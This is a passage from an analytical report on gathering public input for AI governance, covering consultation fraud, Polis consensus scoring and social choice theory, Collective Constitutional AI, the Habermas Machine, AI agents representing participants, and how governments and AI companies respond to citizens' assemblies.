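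They propose a standing system in which anyone affected by an AI product can report a bad experience. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts when a pattern appears. They model it on the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. A single report proves little, since people fall ill for many reasons, so analysts look for problems that turn up unusually often after a particular vaccine. Such reports helped show that the raised risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men.

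For the children's chatbot, the body could let parents and teenagers report when the chatbot brought up something private at a bad moment. Suppose it normally received two reports a week per 100,000 users, and nine after an update. It wouldn't know the true number of incidents, because most people never report anything. But if people were as likely to report as before, the rise would be good evidence of a new fault. A newspaper story could produce the same rise by reminding people that they can report, so the body would need to check whether the rise followed the update or a story. It would also need to ask the company for the number of users to calculate the rate.

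An outside administrator is independent but can't see the company's data or change the product. Dai and colleagues also warn that reports are one-sided by design, that groups may try to game them, and that such independent projects often close when their grants end. They know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. An intermediate body can best use reports as a source of questions. If hundreds of parents complain about the same thing, that is a reason to put it before an assembly, but the number of complaints can't show what parents in general think.

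### Fake comments and AI agents

People can use false identities in any consultation that lets participants put themselves forward. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

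Both supporters and opponents of repeal submitted fake comments. Internet providers funded a campaign that cost $4.2 million and produced over 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, or about 50 cents each. Its contractors had promised to find real supporters, but mostly used the names and addresses of people who had not agreed to the comments. A 19-year-old student submitted more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names. The commission repealed the rules that December. Its officials could not have learned what the public wanted from the comment totals.

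Investigators could recognise much of the fraud because the campaigns reused the same phrases in millions of comments. AI agents can remove that clue by wording every comment differently and giving each a plausible job, home town and grievance. They can also answer follow-up questions in character. Westwood's survey-taking agent suggests that online panels are vulnerable too. AI interviewers may be more vulnerable because one side of the conversation is already a machine.

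AI agents also make it harder to say which comments are fake. Somebody might tell an agent to "object to anything that weakens privacy" and never read the 40 comments it sends in a year. The opinion is real, but the person no longer puts in the effort that used to make a written comment informative. A body should probably accept such comments if the sender discloses that an agent was used, and count the sender once.

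One technical defence is a personhood credential, which lets people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. The Collective Intelligence Project helped write a paper on the idea. A credential can limit each person to one submission, but it can't stop them from lending it or pasting in AI-written text.

Sortition is a much stronger defence against fake participants. If people can enter the lottery only with a single-use code, posted to an address the organisers chose, an attacker can't enter repeatedly. Meeting face to face then confirms that members are real. For open calls, the body should announce in advance that it will collect arguments and ignore totals, so that there is little reason to flood it with submissions. It can also write to a random sample of the people named on submissions. If 60 out of 200 reply that they never sent anything, about 30% of the submissions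 are fraudulent, and probably more, because letters to invented people get no reply.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore's plan of August 2026 has three tiers, with the slower ones correcting the fastest. In the first, AI companies would use their own models to ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months this would produce an interim global constitution for AI, with results broken down by region so that disagreements stay visible. In the second, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and revise it. In the third, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text. The result would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no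 court enforces but which governments face consequences for flouting.

The plan starts with the companies because of their reach. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Meta AI has about as many, and Gemini has more than 900 million. Landemore acknowledges that the users may be unrepresentative, that the companies would control the models, and that outsiders couldn't see how a model turned millions of answers into a text. She suggests having several models debate the draft to create a record of their disagreements. That would help less if the models have similar biases. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that the values of 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed.

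She answers the complaint about representation by arguing that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations built on them and corrected the exclusion. But that correction took many decades and a great deal of campaigning. Here, correction would depend on the second and third tiers, which have neither a budget nor a mandate. Companies could carry out only the first tier alone, and a company pleased with the draft would have little reason to pay for an assembly that might rewrite it.

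Reaching more people also improves accuracy less than it seems to. Suppose a third of the world's adults use chatbots, and that 70% of users but only 40% of everyone else would let AI systems make medical decisions. The figure for all adults would then be 50%. A consultation on the platforms would find 70%, whether it reached a million users or a billion, while a random sample of 2,000 adults would come within about two points of the true figure. Surveys can also be fast. Gallup's World Poll already interviews around 1,000 people in each of more than 140 countries in a typical year, and includes people who are offline. An accelerated programme could ask a few questions about AI on a similar timetable to Landemore's first tier.

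A platform with a billion users can reach people with rare experiences. If a problem affects one user in 100,000, a sample of 2,000 will almost certainly miss it, but the platform will have about 10,000 users who could describe it. The same applies to speakers of small languages and people in unusual jobs. This reach is useful for finding out what to ask, but it is a poor reason to let companies measure the answers.

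An intermediate body could get most of that benefit without letting the companies run the exercise. The companies would only show an invitation to some of their users, and an auditor would check that those users were chosen at random. The invitation would link to the body's own website, and the body would set the questions, choose the interviewer and keep the transcripts. It would put the same questions to a separate random sample that includes people who have never used a chatbot, and publish the two sets of answers side by side. Companies might refuse, since they would be advertising a process they don't control. The body could still go ahead with the separate sample, and would mainly lose the rare cases. In either case, the first tier should produce a list of issues for people to discuss. Calling that list a constitution would give the views of chatbot users an advantage that later assemblies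 might struggle to undo.

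## Turning many answers into one public finding

The body has to combine the answers it gathers, whether they come from an assembly, an online panel or an AI interviewer, and the rule it uses can determine what the public appears to want. Suppose 1,000 people vote on two statements about AI and fall into two opinion groups, one of 900 and one of 100.

| Statement | Support among the 900 | Support among the 100 | Overall support | Consensus score |
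|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.19 |
| Y | 70% | 65% | 69.5% | 0.45 |

X wins comfortably on a simple count, but Y wins easily on the consensus score, although the votes are the same.

### The consensus score

The score comes from Polis, a free online platform where participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. Governments in Finland, the Netherlands and Taiwan have used it. The software first sorts participants into groups that vote alike. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the next step, which is to estimate each group's support for a statement:

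> (1 + number who agree) ÷ (2 + number who vote)

The score is the product of these estimates across all the groups. If everyone votes on both statements, the results are:

> X: (811 ÷ 902) × (21 ÷ 102) ≈ 0.19
>
> Y: (631 ÷ 902) × (66 ÷ 102) ≈ 0.45

The added 1 and 2 matter only when a statement has few votes. If two people have seen a statement and both support it, its support counts as 75% instead of 100%, and a statement nobody has seen counts as having 50% support.

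The score is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", and it limits what a large group can achieve alone. Even if all 900 people in the large group supported X, its score would rise only to 0.21. Each member of the small group has far more influence, because ten of them can move their group's support by ten percentage points, which would take 90 people in the large group. This extra influence is welcome if the 100 people in the small group are a minority with a lot at stake. But in an open consultation they could be a campaign's supporters who joined together and voted alike, so the score is safer when a lottery has picked the participants.

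Other rules for finding bridging statements can pick different ones. Remesh, the software behind the first Global Dialogues pilot, ranks a statement by its support in the least supportive group. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares this rule with Polis's, using groups of 70 and 30 people and two statements with 60 supporters each. In both groups, 60% of people support the first statement. Everyone in the small group supports the second, but only 30 people, or 43%, in the large group do. Remesh's rule ranks the first statement higher, while Polis's score ranks the second higher, by 0.43 to 0.36, even though most of the larger group doesn't support it.

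*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) concedes that Remesh's rule ignores the groups' sizes and lets the least agreeable group decide everything. The paper proposes a more flexible formula, with one setting for how much group size counts and another for how much extra weight less supportive groups get. When the formula is applied to X and Y as a weighted average, with size counting in full, X wins by 77% to 69% if the second setting is 1, and Y wins by 69% to 68% if it is 2. Neither value is more correct, so the body should settle on its rule before anyone votes.

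#### Where the groups come from

The score also depends on how the software divides people. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Polis's developers limited it to reporting two to five groups, yet organisers and journalists often present the number of groups as a discovery about the public. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) similarly suggests that some bridging software may produce polarised camps even when the votes contain none.

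Blair and colleagues tested how much the grouping matters, using data from French voters who had marked every presidential candidate they approved of. In the 2007 data, 47% approved of the centrist François Bayrou, but he came 11th out of 12 on Polis's score because of how the software had drawn the groups. The researchers then hid most of the votes to reflect the fact that people on Polis usually see only some of the statements. When they left very few votes and imitated how Polis chooses what to show, the score's ranking tended to run opposite to its ranking from the full data.

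The paper proposes using many divisions instead of one. To score a statement, the software would take each of the other statements, split participants into those who agree with it and those who disagree, and check whether the statement being scored has support on both sides. The score is the average over these splits. In the paper's tests, this score was much more stable. An election with a dozen candidates isn't much like a conversation with hundreds of statements, but a body could easily run both methods on its own data and report any statement whose rank changes a lot.

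#### Vague and bland statements

The evidence so far suggests that vagueness does not help a statement pass a rule that requires support in every group. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that highly ambiguous statements did not win over people who were initially opposed, and made supporters less enthusiastic. People apparently want to know what a proposal would mean in practice.

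A clear statement can still be a platitude that settles nothing. Hardly anyone would vote against "AI should be respectful", so it would score highly in almost any exercise. Blair and colleagues suggest having people or a language model rate how substantial each statement is and giving platitudes less weight, but that would let the raters influence the result. A safer approach is to ask participants to state who should do what, and to report the contested statements alongside the popular ones.

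### What every rule gives up

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to public control of AI and describes properties that people might want in a rule for combining preferences. Polis's score has only some of them.

| Property | What it requires | Does Polis's score have it? |
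|---|---|---|
| Majority | If most people prefer one option to another, the other doesn't win | No. Among people who support only one of X and Y, X has 135 more supporters |
| Pareto efficiency | An option doesn't win if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone | Yes, if the groups are fixed and everyone votes on everything |
| Participation | Nobody gets a worse result by taking part than by staying away | Not guaranteed, since one more voter can change the groups |
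| Proportionality | A group with 10% of the people can determine at least 10% of the decisions | No. The small group can block statements but can't get its own favourites through |

No rule for combining answers can have every desirable property. Suppose an assembly is considering three options for a chatbot's memory: switching it off, having it expire each year, and parental control. A third of the members rank the options in that order. Another third rank expiry first, then parental control, then switching off. The rest rank parental control first, then switching off, then expiry. Two-thirds then prefer switching off to expiry, two-thirds prefer expiry to parental control, and two-thirds prefer parental control to switching off, so whichever option the body reports, two-thirds of the assembly would prefer a different one.

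Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty is general. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can always meet three conditions: respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options without regard to the others, and not making one person a dictator. Agree-or-disagree votes avoid part of the problem because people don't rank anything. But Polis's score still breaks the second condition, because adding a statement can change the groups and so reverse the order of X and Y.

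*Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) proves that no rule for combining answers is immune to groupthink under every pattern of social influence, unless everyone already has the same first choice. Collecting private answers before any discussion, as deliberative polls do, therefore helps.

The body has to decide which property matters most for its question. If a regulator needs one rule for all children's chatbots, majority support is hard to ignore. If the regulator wants to know where opposed groups could work together, a bridging score is more useful. If it wants to know the range of opinion, the body should pick a set of statements in proportion to how many people hold them. As *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes, choosing several representative statements can guarantee minorities a place without requiring each statement to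 be common ground. With ten places, the group of 900 would get nine and the group of 100 would get one.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) suggests ways to compare sets of statements, including how many people they leave unrepresented, whether at least one statement satisfies every group, and how many statements repeat each other. These measures can inform the choice, but they can't determine how much to value common ground. According to *Computing Consensus* (2026), technologists who say they can save democracy are also promoting a particular idea of democracy.

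### Collective Constitutional AI, from statements to a model

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used public statements to train a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe each step unusually openly in *Collective Constitutional AI*, including the decisions they found subjective. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles, called the constitution, and is then trained to be more likely to give the kind of answer that fits those principles better.

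| Step | What happened | Where staff used judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 1,002 American adults took part | Choosing the country, and screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI |
| Starting statements | Staff supplied 21 examples | Choosing them, including seven inspired by Anthropic's own constitution |
| Moderation | Participants submitted 1,127 statements and 275 remained | Deciding what was duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or nonsensical |
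| Selection | Polis found two groups, and staff took the statements with the highest consensus scores | Choosing the score, and stopping at 95 distinct ideas |
| Merging | Three people combined similar statements | Deciding which statements meant the same thing |
| Rewriting | Staff turned the results into 75 instructions to the model | Choosing words that kept the original meaning |
| Training | Staff trained one model on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's | Using the same practice prompts for both |
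| Testing | Staff compared the models on ability, bias, political opinions, helpfulness and harm | Choosing the tests |

Moderation removed about three-quarters of the statements. Many were duplicates, but staff also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution couldn't give the model that ability. That made sense for training a model, but an intermediate body should still pass such a statement on, because the company could act on it in another way.

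The limit of 95 ideas came from the number in Anthropic's constitution, not from public opinion. Matching that number made the two models easier to compare and reduced the risk of training problems. With this limit, a statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included, or roughly 85% support in both groups. Two of the starting statements fell short. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The public's constitution therefore doesn't address one of the main value conflicts that staff had asked about.

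Merging also changed how much each idea counted. Anthropic's constitution used the word "harmless" six times, which gave the idea extra weight in training. Staff removed such repetition from the public's version so that an idea wouldn't count more just because several people had submitted it. This was reasonable, but nobody had asked participants which principles mattered most to them.

The votes were sparse too. Participants cast 38,252 votes, so the average person voted on at most one in seven of the 275 statements. Blair and colleagues found Polis's score unreliable when votes are this sparse. The published group sizes, 708 and 386, also add up to more than the 1,002 people in the sample.

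*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The consensus score was meant to prevent this, and it does protect a minority that forms its own group. But if 10% of each group opposes a principle, the score is still about 0.81 and the principle is included. So the objection is fair for minorities spread across the groups, such as people with an unusual disability.

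#### What the tests found

The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it forbade bad behaviour.

The public's model was about as able as the other, scoring 72.3% on a broad knowledge test and 85.6% on school mathematics, against the other's 72.4% and 85.2%. It showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Staff had changed only the constitution in training, so it probably caused the difference. However, the public's model was two to three percentage points less representative of every political group's opinions, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

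Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant difference in harm. The paper calls the harm measure "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in a table, so it isn't clear which model did better. The gap was small, equivalent to raters choosing one model about 53% of the time.

Principles can affect a model's answers in ways that voters may not have expected. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained that the landing was real, while the other model declined to take a view. But the public's constitution also included a principle to choose the "least scary" response, and the public's model refused to write a scary story about death. People who voted for that principle may not have been thinking of fiction. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, which would help them see what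 they are voting for.

#### What followed

The tests didn't directly measure whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow specific principles. Bachmann and colleagues criticise the selection step because it offers no formal guarantees and doesn't use established results from social choice theory. They would treat selection as an election with multiple winners, in which the candidates are values and the winning set is the constitution.

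The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited this research. But the public had no comparable role in the constitution of January 2026.

### The Habermas Machine

People did the merging and rewriting in that exercise, but a language model can also write the collective statement. The best-known system that does this is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024 after experiments with 5,734 people in Britain.

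The participants worked in small groups on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. Each member privately wrote an opinion. One model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then held a simulated election using the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Members wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and the system revised it.

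Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to four people changing sides in an evenly split group of 100. Groups whose members exchanged opinions without a mediator didn't converge this way. The revised statements also reflected minority criticisms, although support for the majority's position grew.

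This is good evidence that a model can draft a statement a small group will accept, but weaker evidence that it can replace a skilled facilitator, because the human mediators were ordinary participants. More agreement also isn't always an improvement. The designers trained the system to write statements people would approve of, and people may approve of a statement because it leaves out what divides them. A body that wants to report public opinion should use such a system to draft statements of common ground, and report the members' original opinions separately.

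Results can also include predicted preferences. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) explains that Remesh asks each participant to vote on only some responses and uses a model to infer the missing votes. The percentages Remesh reports combine real and inferred votes. A body that uses such figures should say how many people actually voted on each statement.

### AI agents standing in for the public

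The Habermas Machine still needs people to write and criticise. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could take over the discussion. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind. Each "pluralistic agent" interviews one person, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another agent drafts the policy.

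In the first experiment, the agents represented simulated people and wrote policies on how to govern large groups of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, they agreed at the earliest point allowed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the text. The researchers concluded that this task didn't produce enough real disagreement, so they switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for another. An intermediate body could also ask people to divide a budget, since it is harder to agree on one by being vague.

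The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three ways of setting a budget: discussing it themselves with four AI agents, letting an agent represent them, and giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for the single model. They considered the first two about equally fair.

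The paper reports that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct participation, based on a questionnaire after each process. When participants compared the three processes at the end, the agents closed about 58% of the gap. More importantly, nobody in the experiment talked to another human participant. When the researchers asked people to imagine discussing the policy with other humans, about half preferred that to using an agent.

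Satisfaction also doesn't show that an agent represented someone well. One participant felt that their agent "was steamrolled", and in nearly 6,000 further discussions on behalf of simulated people, agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those on the four other models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. People who knew how to instruct an agent, or could pay for a better one, would therefore have more say.

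A body could reduce these differences by giving everyone the same model, limiting the length of messages and randomizing the speaking order. It still shouldn't count the agents' conclusions as public opinion. People change their minds when they hear arguments, and participants changed their budgets more when they took part directly than when an agent represented them. Agents would be more useful for preparation, such as finding objections to a draft question before the body puts it to an assembly. Anthis and colleagues also recommend using them to amplify human input, not to replace it.

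### How models narrow the range of views

In a 2024 study, James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer survey questions as if it were various Americans. On average, its answers were close to those of real people, but they varied much less. A body that used a model to fill gaps in its data might therefore get the average about right but miss people with unusual opinions.

Anthis and colleagues cite research showing that newer models also reflect a fairly narrow set of human values. When researchers assigned agents opposing political positions, the agents drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated. Groups of agents also developed biases that no single agent had. An agent that represents its person accurately at first could therefore come to express the model's views instead.

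Summaries can also leave out minority views. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, a 2023 paper on using language models with the platform, reports that the limited amount of text models could read at once reduced the quality of the results. Current models can read far more, but their summaries still have to leave things out. If 5% of respondents want a ban and give ten different reasons, an otherwise accurate summary might omit all ten because each is rare, and readers might not learn that anyone wanted a ban.

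### Checking an AI summary

Suppose the body has 60,000 written answers about children's chatbots and uses a model to sort and summarise them. It should first run the same task on models from several companies. Where the models interpret an answer differently, a person should read it. Even when the models agree, they can be wrong, since they may share the same biases.

People also need to check answers that the models agree on. Two readers could independently sort a random sample of 400 without seeing the models' results. If the models sorted 95% of these correctly, the true figure for all 60,000 answers would probably be within about two percentage points of that. A sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including a view that 1% of respondents hold. The readers should look for errors in the summary and views missing from it, and spend extra time on answers the models labelled "other".

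Participants should then say whether the summary represents what they meant. In Remesh's version of this step, experts review the model's text before participants vote on each statement. The body should publish approval for each opinion group, because 85% approval overall could hide a small group that rejects the summary. People may also approve of a text because it is pleasant to read, so it helps to offer an alternative summary. Gelauff describes a randomised trial in which a nationally representative sample compared summaries made by different methods. People felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by Polis's. The body could run a similar comparison and ask everyone what the summary left out.

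Minority reports can include what the summary left out. Assembly members can write their own, but people who answered an online questionnaire usually can't meet to do so. For them, the body could publish the statements that each group supports most strongly and the others reject, with the numbers for and against and a few typical answers in the respondents' own words.

Finally, outsiders should be able to repeat the analysis. Gelauff found that the votes Polis exports aren't enough to reproduce its groups, because the software updates the groups during a conversation and each update builds on the last. The body should therefore recalculate the groups from the complete votes after the exercise closes. It should publish the code, the settings and each anonymous participant's group along with the votes. For an AI summary, it should also publish the exact instructions given to each model and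 the model's version. Companies withdraw old models, so it should keep every model's output in case nobody can run the analysis again.

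## Getting governments and AI companies to respond

Once the body has published a finding that outsiders can check, the recipient decides what to do with it. A docking point sets when the recipient must listen, but not what it must do afterwards. The body should negotiate those obligations before the exercise starts, because a recipient that doesn't yet know the result has less reason to bargain for a way to avoid them.

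### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale for how much power an organisation has handed to a public process. The idea comes from the levels of autonomy used for self-driving cars. The scale starts from an organisation that can make a particular decision without anyone's approval, such as a company deciding what its chatbot may remember about children.

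| Level | What the public process does | Example with the children's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the memory rules itself |
| L1 | Informs the decision. The company chooses when to ask, what to ask and how to use the answer | An assembly recommends that memory expire every year, and the company considers it |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand | The assembly writes the rule, and the company can refuse only on listed grounds |
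| L3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible and answers the question | The company must adopt the rule |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically under set conditions | Every major change to the memory feature triggers an assembly |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Citizens' bodies that check one another control the whole procedure |

A purely advisory body is at level 1 (L1). It reaches L2 only if participants write something that staff can carry out without interpreting it, and the company says in advance what would justify a refusal. At L3 the company gives up its veto, at L4 its control over timing, and at L5 its control over the procedure. An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions, and it can set a time limit on a binding promise, such as two years.

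Giving participants more power isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation could bind itself to a bad decision if the participants were poorly informed or somebody had manipulated the process. They think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects third parties who can't easily opt out and the stakes justify the cost. The children's chatbot meets these conditions fairly well if schools require pupils to use it.

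The paper rates Anthropic's 2023 exercise with the public at L1, and says that fixed criteria for rewording and accepting the results could have made it L2. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, but only L1 when it gives opinions on general policy. A company can evidently hand over many small decisions while keeping the large ones. The paper also rates Meta's public forums at L1. Two of its contributors work at Meta.

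The levels are less helpful for comparing advisory bodies with each other, because a report that a minister never reads and one that parliament has to debate are both L1. The scale also assumes that an organisation gives up the final decision before it gives up the agenda, but East Belgium has done the reverse.

### Five promises a recipient can make

Between ignoring a report and obeying it, a recipient can accept several obligations. Each leaves room for evasion, which careful wording can reduce.

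| Promise | How to keep it and still ignore the public | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reply by a date | Thank the participants and "note" the report | Accept, change, postpone or refuse each recommendation separately |
| Give reasons for refusal | Say that a proposal isn't feasible | Name the fact or risk that decided the matter, and what would change the answer |
| Hold a debate | Hold it after the decision | Hold it beforehand, with the responsible minister or executive present |
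| Put the proposal to a vote | Rewrite the text first, or set a very high threshold | Fix the text's route, the voters and the threshold before the exercise |
| Be bound | Declare the awkward proposals impossible | Let somebody else rule on what is possible |

Debating a petition commits the recipient to very little. In Britain, a committee of MPs considers any petition with 100,000 signatures for debate, but the government doesn't have to change anything afterwards. In the debate, though, a minister has to explain the decision to opponents, who can ask again if the answer is vague.

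A referendum can block a proposal that most voters support. The government of British Columbia promised a referendum on the new voting system that its citizens' assembly proposed. In 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the plan, but the threshold was 60%, so the old system stayed. The government had at least set the threshold before the assembly chose its plan, so nobody could accuse it of raising the threshold because it disliked the plan.

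Binding promises have worked mainly where one person controls the decision. The mayor of Gdańsk, Poland, agreed to carry out any recommendation that at least 80% of assembly members supported. Voters could still hold the mayor responsible, since the mayor had chosen to make the promise. A minister who needs parliament's consent, or a company that must obey the laws of many countries, can't honestly promise as much.

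An AI body could reasonably refuse any commission that doesn't include the first two promises with a 90-day deadline. It should write these terms into its contract, because a company can quietly withdraw a pledge on its website.

### East Belgium's duty to answer

The German-speaking Community of Belgium has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants and a parliament of 25 members. In February 2019 the parliament passed a decree that created the permanent citizens' council and set out what politicians must do with the results:

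1. The council chooses a topic. Residents, the government and parties in parliament can all suggest one.
2. An assembly of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lottery, meets over several weekends and writes recommendations.
3. The members present these to the responsible parliamentary committee at a public meeting.
4. The committee and the minister reply to each recommendation, saying how they will carry it out or why they won't.
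5. The politicians discuss their reply with the assembly's members at a second public meeting.
6. About a year later they meet again to review what has happened.

The second meeting is the best-designed part of the process. A minister can easily refuse in writing, but at the meeting has to defend the refusal to people who have spent weekends on the subject. The review a year later then shows which promises nobody has kept.

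The first assembly, on care, began in March 2020, and the pandemic interrupted it. Later assemblies covered inclusive education and housing. Politicians followed the full procedure and accepted many recommendations at least in part. But some of their replies described measures already planned or under way, so the number accepted overstates what the assemblies changed. Other proposals concerned matters that the region doesn't control. An assembly there could discuss how schools use AI, for instance, but most of the law on what a chatbot may store comes from the European Union.

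Its small size probably helps too. In a parliament of 25, many members will have met an assembly in person, and they may run into the assembly's members again in daily life. In a large country, one named committee should be responsible for the reply, because otherwise every member of parliament can assume that somebody else has read the report.

### France's promise of no filter

French President Emmanuel Macron promised far more in April 2019, when he said that the coming climate convention's proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, a vote in parliament or direct application by the government. Lawyers therefore helped the members turn many of their proposals into legal text. Macron's promise looked like L2, but he had not said on what grounds he could refuse a proposal.

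In June 2020 Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals. He rejected a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour, a levy on large dividends, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministries then worked on the rest, industries lobbied, and parliament passed a climate law in August 2021.

| What the convention proposed | What happened |
|---|---|
| End domestic flights where a train takes less than four hours | The law set the limit at two and a half hours |
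| Tax new cars heavier than 1,400 kg | The government started the tax at 1,800 kg |
| Make ecocide, severe damage to nature, a crime | Parliament created a lesser offence |
| Hold a referendum on adding the climate to the constitution's first article | The two houses disagreed on the wording, and the government gave up |

Counts of how many proposals the government adopted differ widely. Ministers said more than 100 had been carried out at least in part. In March 2021 Reporterre, an environmental news site, found that the government had taken up only about 10% unchanged. Alina Averchenkova, Arnaud Koehl and Graham Smith concluded in 2024 that about a fifth had come fully into force, and roughly half in part or in another form.

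The flight rule explains most of the gap between the counts, because the government could count it as a success, a strict critic as a failure, and a researcher as something in between. The counts also come from different dates, and some include measures that France was already planning. Every proposal has equal weight in these counts, although one rule on home insulation could cut emissions more than ten rules on advertising.

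In February 2021, the convention's members rated the government's response on a scale from 0 to 10. They gave it an average of 3.3 for how it had taken their proposals into account, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France close to the climate target. The members were hardly neutral about their own proposals, but they knew best what each one was meant to do.

Macron could have kept a narrower promise. A president can send a text to parliament but can't stop parliament from amending it, and "without filter" let the members expect that their proposals would go through unchanged. East Belgium's politicians promised only to answer recommendations, which they could do even when they disagreed. An AI body should also decide how to count adopted recommendations before anyone knows the results. After one year and again after three, an outside evaluator could sort every recommendation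 into "adopted as written", "adopted in weaker form", "already planned", "postponed" and "refused".

### What AI companies have done

AI companies have asked the public for advice several times, but they have usually promised little about what they would do with it.

#### OpenAI's grants

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme offered grants of $100,000 each for experiments in collecting public views on how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI funded 10 teams across 12 countries, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), which cites the programme as a demonstration that such methods work in practice. That seems to overstate the result, since the teams built prototypes and OpenAI had not set aside any decision for them to make. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists the problems that the experiments revealed, including frequent shifts in public opinion,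 bias in choosing participants, and difficulty combining answers on polarising issues.

Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks its results fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support, and has asked the company to finish what it started.

#### The 2025 survey

OpenAI went further in August 2025, when it used public views to revise its Model Spec, the document in which it describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. They never commented on the document itself:

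1. Staff chose questions to a chatbot on which people might disagree about the best answer, and prepared four answers to each.
2. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 questions and explained the ranking.
3. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.
4. Where the two rankings differed most, a researcher or another model proposed changes to the text.
5. Internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt.

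On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI takes this as broad agreement with the Model Spec, but the figure is hard to interpret. If the company compared the answers two at a time, a random ranking would agree with participants half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, so its agreement with people might come partly from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

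The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, describes what followed:

| Decision | Subject | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Make clear that models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns | The old wording was ambiguous |
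| Deferred | Allow erotica for consenting adults | It needed more research and safeguards |
| Refused | Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | It could enable individual targeting on a large scale |

LLMBase gives the same account of the last two decisions, and adds that people may not fully weigh safety risks when they rank answers quickly. That makes the refusal easy to defend, since one tailored message looks harmless to the person ranking it and the danger appears only when somebody sends millions. But OpenAI hadn't published this criterion beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would have applied it to a proposal it liked.

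The deferred change is harder to interpret. OpenAI already intended to allow erotica for adults eventually. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that verified adults would get it that December, but the company missed that date. Participants had asked for something that OpenAI wanted to sell, so nobody can say how much their opinion mattered.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its data and admitting the refusals. It also lists serious limits. Staff picked the questions, participants didn't have to weigh one principle against another, and nobody asked them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI said that it was less likely to adopt changes the higher they stood in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the firmest rules were the least open to influence.

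#### The Model Spec of October 2026

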